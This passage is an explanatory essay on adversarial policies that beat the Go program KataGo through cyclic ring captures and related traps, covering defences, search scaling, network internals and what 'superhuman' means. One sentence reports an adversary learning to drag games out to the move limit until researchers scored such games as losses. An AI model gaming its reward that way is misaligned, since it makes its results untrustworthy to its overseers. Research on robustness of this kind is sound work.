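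Results on smaller boards also suggest that the adversary wins because of the ring. It beats KataGo only on boards of at least 12 by 12, the sizes on which it sets up the ring.

### How the adversary found the ring

The second adversary exploited another weakness before it learned to exploit the ring. Pelrine looked at games from different stages of its training, which ran for 545 million steps. After about 220 million steps, the adversary was already beating KataGo's strongest network without search by luring it into building large groups with few liberties, surrounded by single stones that KataGo could capture immediately. Most of these groups were not rings, and the method almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

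From about 270 million training steps, the adversary relied mainly on capturing rings of KataGo's stones, but it struggled against search until nearly 500 million. Pelrine attributes this to the earlier traps closing too quickly. If KataGo can still save its stones until just before the capture, even a modest search will detect the danger in time. The attacks that worked against search left at least three moves between KataGo's last chance to save the ring and its capture.

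As the adversary got better at beating strong KataGo networks, it got worse at beating a very early one. Pelrine hypothesizes that the early network made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and that some of them happened to save its stones, even though it was no better at detecting the trap. If this is right, a weaker agent can be harder to beat with a particular exploit because it plays less efficiently.

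### Win rates against KataGo with search

The second adversary trained against the patched KataGo, so its success might have been due to the patch. The patch does create a weakness, since it forces KataGo to move in some positions where it should pass to avoid losing stones. Another adversary learned to exploit this, but it lost to the original KataGo.

The cyclic attack works on both the original KataGo and the patched version. With 4,096 visits, the patched version lost 95.7% of 1,052 games. The table gives the results against the original.

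| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays at a superhuman level with more than 128 visits. Ten million visits would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The researchers played only 50 games at that level, so the weak opponent's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. They also had to run 1,024 search threads in parallel to finish these games, which makes KataGo somewhat weaker than the number of visits suggests. Even so, a player this strong would normally expect to beat an amateur every time.

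At 4,096 visits, KataGo won 27 games and lost 973, so its average result was −0.946, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. If it played each colour equally often, its exploitability is at least about 0.95, out of a maximum of 1.

The adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits per move. More search didn't help and may have hurt, which suggests that the adversary wins mainly because it has learned a pattern that KataGo misjudges.

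### Amateurs beat the adversary

A Go novice on the research team played both adversaries and won every game, beating the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. The team then let the public play the cyclic adversary for a month on KGS, an online Go server. The adversary played more than 2,300 games and reached about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank.

These games slightly understate the adversary's strength, because it used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' replies. But Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would help much, since the adversary often failed even against other versions of KataGo.

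The adversary loses to amateurs, whom it would easily beat if it were better at Go than KataGo. It beats KataGo only because it has found a specific weakness.

### People can use the attack too

Pelrine learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversary's games and then used it without help from a computer. On KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. It was the strongest program available on the server at the time.

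Pelrine also won after giving JBXKata005 head starts of three, five and finally nine stones. In ordinary play, a professional given nine stones would beat any human or program almost every time. Pelrine had built the inner group by move 38 and completed a loose encirclement by move 141. It had many gaps, so the program could easily have saved its ring, but it didn't.

Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, each playing with 100,000 visits per move. Pelrine built a small group, got the program to surround it, then surrounded the program's ring of stones and secured the capture before the program defended. Pelrine also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

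A person can learn the attack because it doesn't depend on an exact arrangement of stones or sequence of moves, which KataGo could disrupt by replying differently.

The trained adversary also won some games against programs it had not trained against. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero with 40,000 visits and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000 visits, even though its search still used KataGo's network to predict their moves. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program.

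People have since used cyclic attacks successfully against both programs, as well as against Sai and Tencent's FineArt. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) also lists the Chinese program Golaxy among those beaten this way. An attacker can therefore practise on an open-source program and then beat one whose network is secret.

### Why does KataGo misjudge rings?

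Nobody has fully explained the weakness, but some evidence comes from inside KataGo's network. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, so that the ring was complete in one and had a gap in the other. They chose pairs in which this change made almost no difference to the game, with the same groups alive, the same player ahead, and the same best moves. Many versions of KataGo's network still evaluated the two positions very differently. This is like a failed consistency check, and shows that the complete ring itself affects the evaluation.

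The researchers then looked for where in the network the difference arises. KataGo's network processes the board in about 40 layers of 256 channels each, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. In the layers just before the 26th, the numbers for the two positions were fairly similar. In layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board.

Two further comparisons link these channels to rings. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared the original network with a later one trained on ring positions. When the researchers moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, the channels showed no unusual difference, so they don't react to every small change.

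But the problem may start before the channels, since the original and retrained networks already differ in somewhat earlier layers. Wang and colleagues accept that layer 26 may only be where the effect is strongest. They didn't change the values in these channels to see whether KataGo would then judge rings correctly, which would have been a more direct test.

David Wu conjectures that KataGo counts a ring's liberties more than once. To count a group's liberties, the network has to pass information along the group from one stone to the next. In a ring, that information can travel all the way round and return to where it began, and the network may then count the same liberties again. A ring with four liberties might look as if it had eight or twelve, and so seem safe. This would explain why KataGo is so confident about rings that are about to die, but the study of its internal activity doesn't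 test the idea directly.

Wu also suggested that the weakness might come from KataGo's use of convolutional networks, which evaluate a position by combining information from small neighbourhoods of the board. They may learn a local method of judging whether a group is alive that fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this by using self-play to train a strong Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. The adversary trained against KataGo won 2.5% of its games against the new program with 512 visits, and won far more often after further training. Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation, although a much deeper transformer might still avoid the problem.

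Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. An agent that plays only against copies of itself may learn a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails on large rings. Such rings are very rare in normal play, so training would do little to correct the failure. This is also a conjecture. All the programs known to have the weakness probably learned in a similar way, so comparing them can't show whether different training would have prevented it.

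### Ke Jie's account

Ke Jie, a Chinese professional with eight world titles, lost to AlphaGo in 2017. According to a Chinese news post, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (August 2026), he said on a livestream that people can now beat even the best Go programs by pretending to be stupid. He described playing chaotic moves and letting the program follow along until it is gradually worn down, and said this works even when the program gets nine extra stones. He called the weakness a bug and said that exploiting it isn't a matter of real playing strength. He also said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about it at the time.

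This is one player's testimony, and the post includes no game records or search settings. He doesn't name the cyclic attack, but his account matches its history. He says researchers first used very weak programs to beat strong ones, and people then found they could do the same. Pelrine's win after giving nine stones also makes his claim about handicaps believable. His claim about AlphaGo is much harder to check because the program isn't publicly available.

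Chaotic play alone is probably not enough to beat KataGo. Wang and colleagues also tested simple programs that played random moves, filled the edge of the board or copied KataGo's moves in mirror image. None did well once KataGo had at least four visits per move. The cyclic adversary's moves may look just as foolish, but they build a ring and then surround it.

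## Can more search or further training remove the weakness?

David Wu, KataGo's developer, began training the program against cyclic attacks in December 2022. Tseng and colleagues tested his defence and two of their own by training new adversaries against each defended program. Two of the defences trained KataGo on examples of the attack and protected it against the adversary that Wang and colleagues had published. The third used a different type of network, which still lost some games to that adversary. None of the three defences stopped the new adversaries, most of which still won by capturing a ring.

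### Three standards of robustness

Zero exploitability would require an agent to do as well as perfect play allows against every possible opponent. Tseng and colleagues use three standards that an agent could meet without playing perfectly.

An agent is human-robust if opponents can't lead it into game-losing blunders that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. In a hypothetical test, an all-knowing observer could interrupt the agent and ask such a person to choose a few of its moves. If the person would consistently and intentionally win a game that the agent would have lost, the agent is not human-robust. The observer picks the moments because the person couldn't know when the agent is about to blunder. "Intentionally" excludes lucky escapes, such as when a beginner wastes moves capturing dead stones and happens to remove the ones the trap depends on.

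Training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats the agent at a given rate while playing with no more computation per move than the agent. Nobody can measure this minimum, because it covers every possible training method. A successful attack shows only that the minimum is no higher than the computation used to train that adversary. For a win rate of 50%, the minimum can't exceed the computation used to train the agent, since a copy of the agent would win half the games.

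Inference-compute robustness is how quickly an agent's results against an adversary improve as the agent searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly the agent's results improve against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If the agent needs more extra search to beat the adversary than to beat its copy, it is not robust by this measure.

### Starting self-play from ring positions

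Wu's defence starts some of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic adversary's strategy. KataGo plays both sides from there, so its value network can learn from the result who was really winning. These games made up 0.08% of self-play games from December 2022, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players kept finding other ring positions and Wu added them.

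The published adversary eventually stopped winning, but an attacker can also keep training. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against KataGo's network of May 2023, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the network of December 2023, which had received over twice as much of the special training. The retrained adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

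In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack to the training data. By May, the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which builds larger, oblong rings. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its training took 293 V100 GPU-days, in addition to the training of the earlier adversary. They stopped while its win rate was still rising because training against a victim that searches so much had come to require a lot of compute.

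The May network lost more often than the December network, but it faced a newer adversary, so its higher loss rate doesn't mean that the extra training made KataGo easier to beat. The newer adversary also did better against the December network, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the older adversary. The December network was therefore more exploitable than the original figure suggested.

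### The gift attack

Another adversary trained against the December 2023 network exploits a weakness that doesn't involve rings. Tseng and colleagues encouraged it to explore by starting its training from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to capture rings. It won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits. They estimate that this KataGo network needs only 64 visits to play at a superhuman level in ordinary games. Training the adversary took about 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

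The attack uses a pattern that Go players call "sending two, returning one". In a simple case, three points A, B and C lie in a row. KataGo has a stone on B, and the other two points are empty. KataGo adds a stone on A, and the adversary captures both stones by playing on C. KataGo can't immediately play on B to capture the stone on C, because that would return the board to its state before KataGo played on A, which the repetition rule forbids. KataGo has lost two stones and gained nothing in return, and the adversary has arranged the position so that capturing them brings one of its own dead groups back to life.

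It is hard to explain why KataGo gives the stones away, which a human player would not do. KataGo trained with the repetition rule, and its network's input marks the forbidden points. Even without the rule, it would gain nothing from the exchange.

The special training on rings probably didn't cause this weakness, because Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions. He thinks the gift adversary had specialised in setting up the trap against the December network. Wu also added gift positions to the training data, and the May 2024 network lost none of 200 games to this adversary at 512 visits.

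### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's training covered only a few kinds of attack, and only after someone had found them. Tseng and colleagues tried to find and fix many more by training an adversary and its victim in turn. They began with the original adversary and the KataGo network it had beaten. In each round, they trained the victim on a mixture of games, 18% against the latest adversary and 82% against itself. They then froze the victim and trained the adversary until it could beat the victim again or the round reached its compute limit.

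In each round, the victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100%. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, whose games were still in its training data, so forgetting does not explain its later losses.

Over the nine rounds, training the victim took 282 V100 days, and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Defending against a known attack therefore takes much less compute than finding a new one. But the ninth adversary won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

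The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly once their victims used 16 or more visits, but the ninth adversary beat all of those victims, even at 4,096 visits. The victims had therefore been exploitable all along, and the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck refining attacks that didn't work well.

Tseng and colleagues also tested the final victim against an opponent that had not taken part in the nine rounds. They started from the same early version of the original adversary that they had used for the gift attack and trained it only against the final victim. The resulting "atari adversary" won 81% of games at 512 visits. Training it took less than 5% as much compute as training the victim, counting the adversaries used in the defence as part of the victim's total.

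This adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning that the victim could capture them on its next move. It also gets the victim to build a ring held together by bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across a gap one space wide. It is usually a strong shape, because if the opponent plays on one point in the gap, the owner can play on the other and keep the pairs connected. Near the end, the adversary plays into one of the gaps and the victim makes the usual reply. But the reply fills one of the ring's liberties and leaves it with only one, so the adversary captures the whole ring on its next move. The victim could have saved the ring by capturing some of the stones in atari.

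The adversaries used 600 visits per move in these tests, slightly more than the victim's 512, but this difference doesn't explain their success. With only 64 visits, the atari adversary, the gift adversary and a third adversary that became weak when the victim searched more deeply still won between 55% and 91% of their games. Without any search, they won between 13% and 29%.

The nine rounds also made the victim weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits, it lost 66% of its games against the KataGo network it started from, though Tseng and colleagues estimate it was still far stronger than any human.

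### Changing the network

The third defence was the transformer program that Tseng and colleagues had trained by self-play. At 65,536 visits per move, it reached ninth place on the KGS server and won two of three games against professionals. After further training, the cyclic adversary won 78% of its games against the program at the same number of visits.

This attack took a lot of compute relative to the program it beat. Training the transformer took 563 V100 days. Training the original adversary took 2,223, and its further training took another 409. The result shows that transformers can have the weakness, but it gives little indication of how much compute it would take to attack a transformer trained at KataGo's scale.

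Adding a few more layers to the transformer seems unlikely to fix the problem. If it misjudged large rings because its 16 layers were too few to analyse them, it should judge smaller rings on smaller boards much better. But the adversary also beat it on a 13 by 13 board, and the researchers constructed a ring on an 11 by 11 board that the program misjudged with 512 visits.

For comparison, the researchers trained a convolutional network in the same way as the transformer. The adversary that had trained against the transformer also beat this network, so its attack doesn't depend on the type of network. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they got stronger at ordinary Go. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so the transformer may have been slightly more robust at a given strength.

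*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reported better results from combining convolutional and transformer blocks. It compared a ten-block convolutional network with a network that had seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks. Each network played 720 games against the original cyclic adversary, starting from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70% of its games, and the mixed network lost 24%.

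This is good evidence that the network's design affects how well it judges rings, but weak evidence that the mixed network would be hard to exploit, because Ju and colleagues didn't train an adversary against it. Tseng and colleagues' pure transformer also lost few games to the original adversary, but it lost most games to the retrained one.

### What more search can do

The table shows how often each adversary won when its victim used different amounts of search. A dash means Tseng and colleagues don't give a figure.

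| Victim | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original cyclic | – | 97% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic with larger rings | – | 75% | 56% |
| Victim after nine rounds | Ninth-round cyclic | – | 59% | 42% |
| Victim after nine rounds | Atari | 81% | 4% | – |
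| Victim after nine rounds | Stalling | 91% | 5% | – |
| Transformer | Retrained cyclic | – | – | 78% |

More search nearly stops two of the attacks. The atari adversary's win rate falls from 81% to 4% when the victim searches eight times as much. The win rate of the stalling adversary, which passes on its first few moves and then builds a ring, falls by almost the same amount. The atari result fits Pelrine's observation that a modest search often suffices when the capture comes right after the mistake.

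The other cyclic attacks weaken much more slowly as visits increase. Going from 4,096 to 65,536 visits takes 16 times as much computation on every move and divides the adversary's odds of winning by about 5 against the December 2023 network, by 2.4 against the May 2024 network and by 2 against the victim after nine rounds.

Extra search helps more than this in ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues estimate that doubling the transformer's search from 32,768 to 65,536 visits made it 111 Elo points stronger. Four doublings at that rate would divide an equal opponent's odds of winning by about 13. KataGo may gain a different amount from extra search, but their own comparison also suggests that the defended programs need more extra search against the strongest adversaries than they would need to beat copies of themselves.

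The available measurements suggest that a practical increase in search would not be enough to stop these attacks. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, so 65,536 visits take at least 24 seconds. If an adversary's odds of winning kept falling at the same rate with each further doubling of visits, the December 2023 network would need about 32 million visits per move, or more than three hours, to limit its adversary to winning 1% of games. The May 2024 network would need about 4 × 10^11 visits, or more than four years per move. These estimates are extrapolated from two measurements per network, which are too few for a reliable forecast.

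### Why the training didn't generalise

Wu gives an example of how a network can be right about most groups and wrong about rings. Players often have to decide whether an eye is real or false. A false eye looks like an eye, but the opponent can cut apart the stones around it and capture some of them. A common rule of thumb is that an eye is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it.

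The rule can fail when the group forms a ring. The stones on either side of the eye are also connected around the ring, so the opponent can't separate them, and the eye is real. A network that has learned something like this rule would do well in almost all its training games but still misjudge rings.

Training on ring positions can correct many of these mistakes without teaching the network the general principle. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But he thinks there are too many combinations to cover with examples, because rings differ in size and number of liberties, and the groups inside and around them can have eyes of different sizes or be involved in repeated captures. He says that people can often understand the idea after a few examples, while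 networks need to see many variations.

The nine rounds of training support this explanation. The adversaries kept building rings but changed the stones inside them. The second adversary built a very large inner group, the seventh and eighth used groups with repeated captures, and the ninth settled on a small diamond shape. People see these as versions of the same trap, and anyone who can handle one can handle the others, but the victim had to learn to handle each one separately.

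KataGo could also have trained on too few examples, since it began only a few tenths of a percent of its games from special positions. But the victim in the nine rounds played 18% of its games against an adversary and still lost to new versions of the attack. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of different attacks might work, because defending against each known attack takes little compute. They would first need a faster way to find attacks.

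Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play partly by elimination, since programs with different kinds of networks share the weakness and nearly all learned by self-play. But Ju and colleagues trained both of their networks for the full-size board on a million games between strong human amateurs, and the convolutional one still lost 70% of its games from ring positions. This makes self-play a less convincing explanation, since the weakness can arise without it. A simpler explanation for both cases is that rings are rare in the training data, whether the games come from people or programs. Self-play could still make the problem worse, because an agent playing a copy of itself gains nothing by building rings that neither can exploit.

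A fair test would compare self-play with training against a varied population of opponents, using the same network and amount of computation for both. Tseng and colleagues suggest such population methods but didn't try them.

### What the defences achieved

The defences made attacks harder. The original adversary no longer works against KataGo, and *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project, concludes that finding new attacks takes more training computation than it did against the undefended program. Against the December 2023 network, the retrained cyclic adversary built nearly the same shape inside its ring in every game. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the special training had blocked other versions of the attack, leaving few that still worked.

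The new adversaries also needed more supervision. While training for the gift attack, the adversary learned to prolong games with repeated captures until they reached the move limit, which happened in 59% of its games. It stopped only after the researchers counted these games as losses and then scored them worse than any normal loss.

The victim from the nine rounds was the hardest to beat with a newly trained adversary. Neither the atari nor the stalling adversary won more than 5% of games at 4,096 visits, and both had stopped improving. They may have improved again with more training, because the original adversary also made little progress for several hundred V100 days before it suddenly learned an attack that worked against deep search. The ninth adversary's 42% win rate at 65,536 visits also shows that the victim still had weaknesses that search couldn't fix.

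None of the defended programs is human-robust. Tseng and colleagues estimate that an amateur asked to take over at the right moment would avoid the losing blunders almost every time. In most of the cyclic attacks, the amateur would only have to capture the group inside the ring before the adversary captured the ring. A human expert could also carry out several of the attacks on these programs without a computer's help.

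### KataGo after May 2024

KataGo's developers continued training through 2025 to fix particular blind spots and misjudged positions, according to the project's *Extra Networks* page. The page also includes a warning that very small networks have too few layers to take in the whole board at once and may be unusually weak in fights between large groups.

The official networks have also changed. KataGo began releasing larger convolutional networks in May 2024, but Tseng and colleagues didn't attack these because doing so would have required substantial changes to their software. KataGo has more recently released networks based on transformers, according to *Transformers are here* by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis. AI Sensei reports that these networks misread complicated fights less often, but gives no results against cyclic attacks.

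Nobody appears to have published a test of the larger networks or the new transformers against adversaries trained specifically to beat them. These models may evaluate rings much better than the networks that Tseng and colleagues attacked, but their ordinary playing strength and their results against older adversaries cannot establish that. In his interview with Go Magic, Wu describes the weakness as still unsolved as a fundamental research problem.

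## When is it justified to call an agent superhuman?

Wang and colleagues call KataGo superhuman in the title of the paper that shows how to beat it. The title is consistent with the result because people use "superhuman" in several senses, and an agent can be superhuman in one sense but not in another.

### Four claims behind one word

Calling an agent superhuman may mean that

- it wins matches against the best human players,
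- it chooses better moves than they do on average, in ordinary positions,
- it chooses at least as well as they do in every legal position, or
- no human can beat it, even after preparing for it.

We can write the two claims about moves in terms of errors. Let e_A(s) be the probability that the agent makes an error in position s, e_H(s) the probability that a top human player does, and D(s) how often position s comes up in ordinary play. The agent is better on average if

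Σ D(s) × e_A(s) < Σ D(s) × e_H(s).

It is at least as good everywhere if e_A(s) ≤ e_H(s) for every legal position s.

Suppose a human player and an agent each choose a move in 10,000 ordinary positions, and the player makes 500 errors while the agent makes 20. The agent is far better on average. But if five of its errors are in positions that the player always gets right, it is weaker than the player in those positions. If people can steer a game into one of them, they can learn to beat the agent.

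| Claim | What supports it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Wins matches against the best humans | Even games against top players, or close games in which the agent gives a handicap | Losing such a match under normal conditions |
| Better moves on average | Error rates for both on the same ordinary positions, judged by an oracle | A lower human error rate on those positions |
| At least as good in every legal position | A proof, or a check of every position | One position that people reliably play better |
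| No prepared human can beat it | Failed attempts by people with access, time and a reward | One person who wins repeatedly |

Researchers have rarely made the comparison in the second row. In chess endings, Anderson and colleagues used positions from human games, while Haque and colleagues tested Leela on nearly every position in nine small endings, so we can't compare the two error rates. Go has no oracle for full-board positions, and researchers usually judge moves with KataGo itself. The belief that Go programs choose better moves on average is therefore based mostly on the games they win.

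In a large game, nobody can confirm that an agent is at least as good as people in every position, but a single counterexample refutes the claim. The rings are counterexamples for the KataGo networks that lost to ring attacks. In Connect Four, a program that looks up its moves in Böck's table is at least as good as people in every position because it never makes an error.

Failed attempts by prepared humans to beat an agent give only limited support for calling it superhuman. If 20 professionals each played ten games against an agent and lost all 200, the 3/n rule would put their chance of winning a game at no more than about 1.5%, assuming the games are independent. Another player could still have an idea that none of the 20 tried.

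This last claim must also account for the game value, because a loss counts against an agent only if perfect play would have avoided it. For example, anyone who knows the nim-sum formula and moves first from heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 will beat even a perfect Nim program.

### The match of July 2026

Shin Jin-seo, the South Korean professional ranked first in the world, played three games against KataGo in Seoul on 17, 19 and 21 July 2026. He played Black and started each game with two stones on the board.

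| Game | Moves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 245 | Shin resigned |
| 2 | 290 | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 3 | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 points |

The results come from three Korean reports. *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) covers the first game, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) the second, and *신진서, 최강 바둑 AI '카타고'에 2연승…역전 우승* (김, 2026) the third.

Shin had five hours per game plus one 30-second overtime period, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026) and a 凤凰网 article both report these limits, citing the Korean news agency Yonhap. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), KataGo also had to stop computing while Shin was thinking. The limits are consistent with 天's report that the second game took about 4 hours and 50 minutes. KataGo's 145 moves took at most 48 minutes, so Shin used at least about four of his five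 hours.

KataGo ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards, in a system the online Go platform Tygem set up for the match. 김 and IT之家 both report the cards but not the network or the number of visits. By Wang and colleagues' figure, a good home computer makes at most about 55,000 visits in 20 seconds, and four cards may have made more. Even a tenth of 55,000 is far above the 128 visits at which they estimate KataGo becomes superhuman in ordinary games.

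The reports disagree about komi. 김 writes that KataGo received 18.5 points in return for the two stones, which would have made the games roughly even. But IT之家 gives 18.5 points as Shin's lead at the start and puts his chance of winning at 99%, which would make no sense in an even game. In *go lives*, Lantz interviews the Go teacher Nate Morse, who says that komi was half a point and that two stones are worth about 18 or 18.5 points. Morse is almost certainly right, and 김 seems to have mistaken the value of the handicap for komi.

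### Why needing a handicap is evidence of strength

The match is evidence that KataGo is stronger than the best human even though KataGo lost it, because Shin started each game with a large lead and KataGo reduced that lead in all three.

The final margin depends on the opening lead and on how many points each player's moves gave away:

Shin's margin = 18.5 − (points Shin gave away) + (points KataGo gave away).

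Shin won the second game by 4.5 points, so he gave away 14 more points than KataGo did. In the third game, he gave away 7 more. If he had started level and each move had lost as many points, he would have lost these games by those margins. In the first game, he lost the whole lead. IT之家 reports that his estimated chance of winning began to fall after move 70, and that KataGo was ahead by move 102.

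This calculation probably overstates the difference between them, because a player who is far ahead will often give up a few points to avoid a risky fight. The opening lead is also an estimate. 羊城晚报 puts it at about 17 points, which would reduce the differences to 12.5 and 5.5.

If the 99% estimate is accurate, the first result would be unlikely between equally strong players. Programs learn to estimate winning chances mainly from games against themselves, so the 99% applies to a game between equals. A player with a 99% chance in each of three games would lose at least one only about 3% of the time. One loss is therefore some evidence that Shin was the weaker player.

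We would have learned less about the size of the gap from three even games. With a lead of 600 Elo points, KataGo would win about 97% of even games and all three about 91% of the time, but it would also be likely to win all three if its lead were 1,000 points. A handicap that makes the games close is a better measure of the gap.

Three games are still too few to measure the gap precisely. Shin won two of the three, so his true chance of winning at this handicap could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%. Other results suggest two stones are usually not enough. Morse says FineArt, Tencent's Go program, wins about 90% of its online games against professionals at this handicap, with one minute per move. The Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, cited by 凤凰网, says KataGo had also dominated earlier two-stone games against professionals.

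Shin's success may be partly due to the conditions. He had far more time than those professionals, and Morse says that the organisers had toned down some of KataGo's features for handicap games. KataGo learned these features from games in which one side searched more than the other. They lead it to choose complicated, aggressive moves that a player with less search would struggle to answer. Without them, a program that is behind is less likely to complicate the game. According to 김, Shin told reporters that KataGo doesn't gamble even when it is losing. In 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026), he says he would like to try harder terms next time.

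The match also supports the claim that KataGo chooses better moves on average, though only in three games and based on a program's estimate of move quality. An agent can be better on average without being better at every part of the game. Morse thinks that Shin calculated variations more accurately than KataGo in all three games, but that KataGo was much better at judging which of the resulting positions was best.

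### Beating KataGo without an exploit

Shin won by protecting his lead. In the second game, he chose a long, known sequence of moves in the lower right corner that lasted until move 53 and covered almost a quarter of the board. This left KataGo less room to catch up. In the third, he avoided large fights and built territory along the top and in the centre.

A ring attack works from an even start, and also when the attacker gives KataGo a handicap. KataGo's own estimates show it ahead until just before the attack succeeds. In the second game against Shin, by contrast, Shin's estimated chance of winning was 99% at the start and never fell below 89%, and Shin won.

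KataGo may not have made a single error in either of its losses to Shin. It gave Shin a two-stone handicap, so its position was almost certainly lost from the start, and it could make an error only after Shin had given the win away. Nobody can prove that Shin never did, but these losses are not evidence that KataGo misplays any position. In a ring attack, however, KataGo makes a mistake that an ordinary amateur would avoid.

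Shin's approach would make sense against any strong player who gave him two stones, whereas the cyclic adversary's approach loses to amateurs.

A win isn't an exploit just because the player prepared for it. Morse says Shin had memorised KataGo's answers to the corner sequence, so he could play it without getting lost in the complications. That is ordinary opening study, and it would have helped against other opponents too. Nothing in these reports suggests that Shin tried to build a ring, so his match doesn't test whether KataGo can now defend against one.

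### Should an agent have to play well from any position?

Lan and colleagues argue that people can play Go from any legal position, so researchers should test agents there too. The Shin match offers some support. Morse explains that two handicap stones are equivalent to Black playing a move, White passing, and Black playing again. The resulting position is legal, and although it would hardly ever arise in a sensible game from the empty board, Go players have long used such starts to compare players of different strength. KataGo had trained for handicap games, though, so the position was more familiar to it than many of those Lan and colleagues tested.

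Their argument requires that people play some legal positions better than KataGo. Being able to play from any position is not enough, because KataGo can also choose a legal move from any position. The amateurs in Lan and colleagues' study recognised most of KataGo's bad moves, but they saw the better move alongside, and the boards were only a stone or two away from real games. Nobody has shown that people play well from typical legal positions, which look far stranger than those boards.

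A good reply to complaints about chessboards full of queens is that developers built these agents to win from the standard start. That reply doesn't cover the ring attack, which begins from an empty board, or the mistakes an agent makes when people use it to analyse their own games.

The test positions should therefore depend on what the developer claims. If the claim is only that an agent wins matches from the standard start, its errors on random boards don't matter unless an opponent can reach those boards during a game. All of those errors count against a claim that the agent chooses better moves than people in every position.

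### Average and worst-case strength

Wang and colleagues, and later Tseng and colleagues, distinguish an agent's average strength from its worst-case strength. On their view, KataGo is superhuman in ordinary games but vulnerable to simple attacks, and improving its average strength doesn't necessarily fix that vulnerability. The evidence supports this distinction well. For example, Tseng and colleagues' transformer became more vulnerable to the original cyclic adversary as it got stronger at ordinary Go.

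An agent's average strength depends on what its opponents know. Suppose an agent wins 99% of its ordinary games on a public server but only 10% of games against people who use a known exploit. If one opponent in ten learns the exploit, the agent's overall win rate falls to about 90%, although the agent hasn't changed. An average measured before anyone published the exploit would then be too high.

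Worst-case strength also needs a standard. Zero exploitability would be too strict for comparing agents with people, because no human meets it in Go either. Tseng and colleagues' idea of human-robustness is more useful because it compares the agent with a person of ordinary skill instead of perfect play.

### Do people have similar weaknesses?

One partly valid objection is that humans may also have weaknesses that nobody has found, because nobody has searched for them as hard. The cyclic adversary played a million training games. Playing that many against one person would take 114 years without a break, even at one hour per game. A person also changes while playing, whereas researchers can freeze a network and attack the same copy for months. We therefore have no measurement of human exploitability to compare with KataGo's.

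The first game against Shin suggests that an unfamiliar move can unsettle even the best human. On move 3, KataGo approached a corner in a very unusual way. Morse says Shin took this as a sign that KataGo was choosing moves to exploit him rather than playing the best ones. He played too defensively at first, felt this forced him to be too aggressive later, and started a fight he couldn't win. This is Morse's account of a post-game interview, and KataGo might have won anyway, so we can't tell how much the unusual move contributed.

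Still, KataGo's known weakness would be just as serious if people had an undiscovered one. The objection is strongest against comparisons that hold KataGo to perfect play and people to a lower standard, and much weaker against the ring attack, because people have shown that they can handle the position.

People can also change their play after losing. JBXKata005 lost 14 of 15 games to Pelrine's attack, and it seems unlikely that a professional would lose to the same trap that often, though nobody has run this experiment. Developers can retrain a network between matches, as Wu did with KataGo, but Tseng and colleagues then found new versions of the attack. A fair comparison would give attackers the same number of games against a person as against an agent, with a stated rule on whether the person and the agent may learn between games.

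The evidence so far justifies calling KataGo superhuman at ordinary Go when it has enough search, but it doesn't justify saying that the versions researchers attacked play better than people in every position, or that no prepared human can beat them.

### A form for reporting strength

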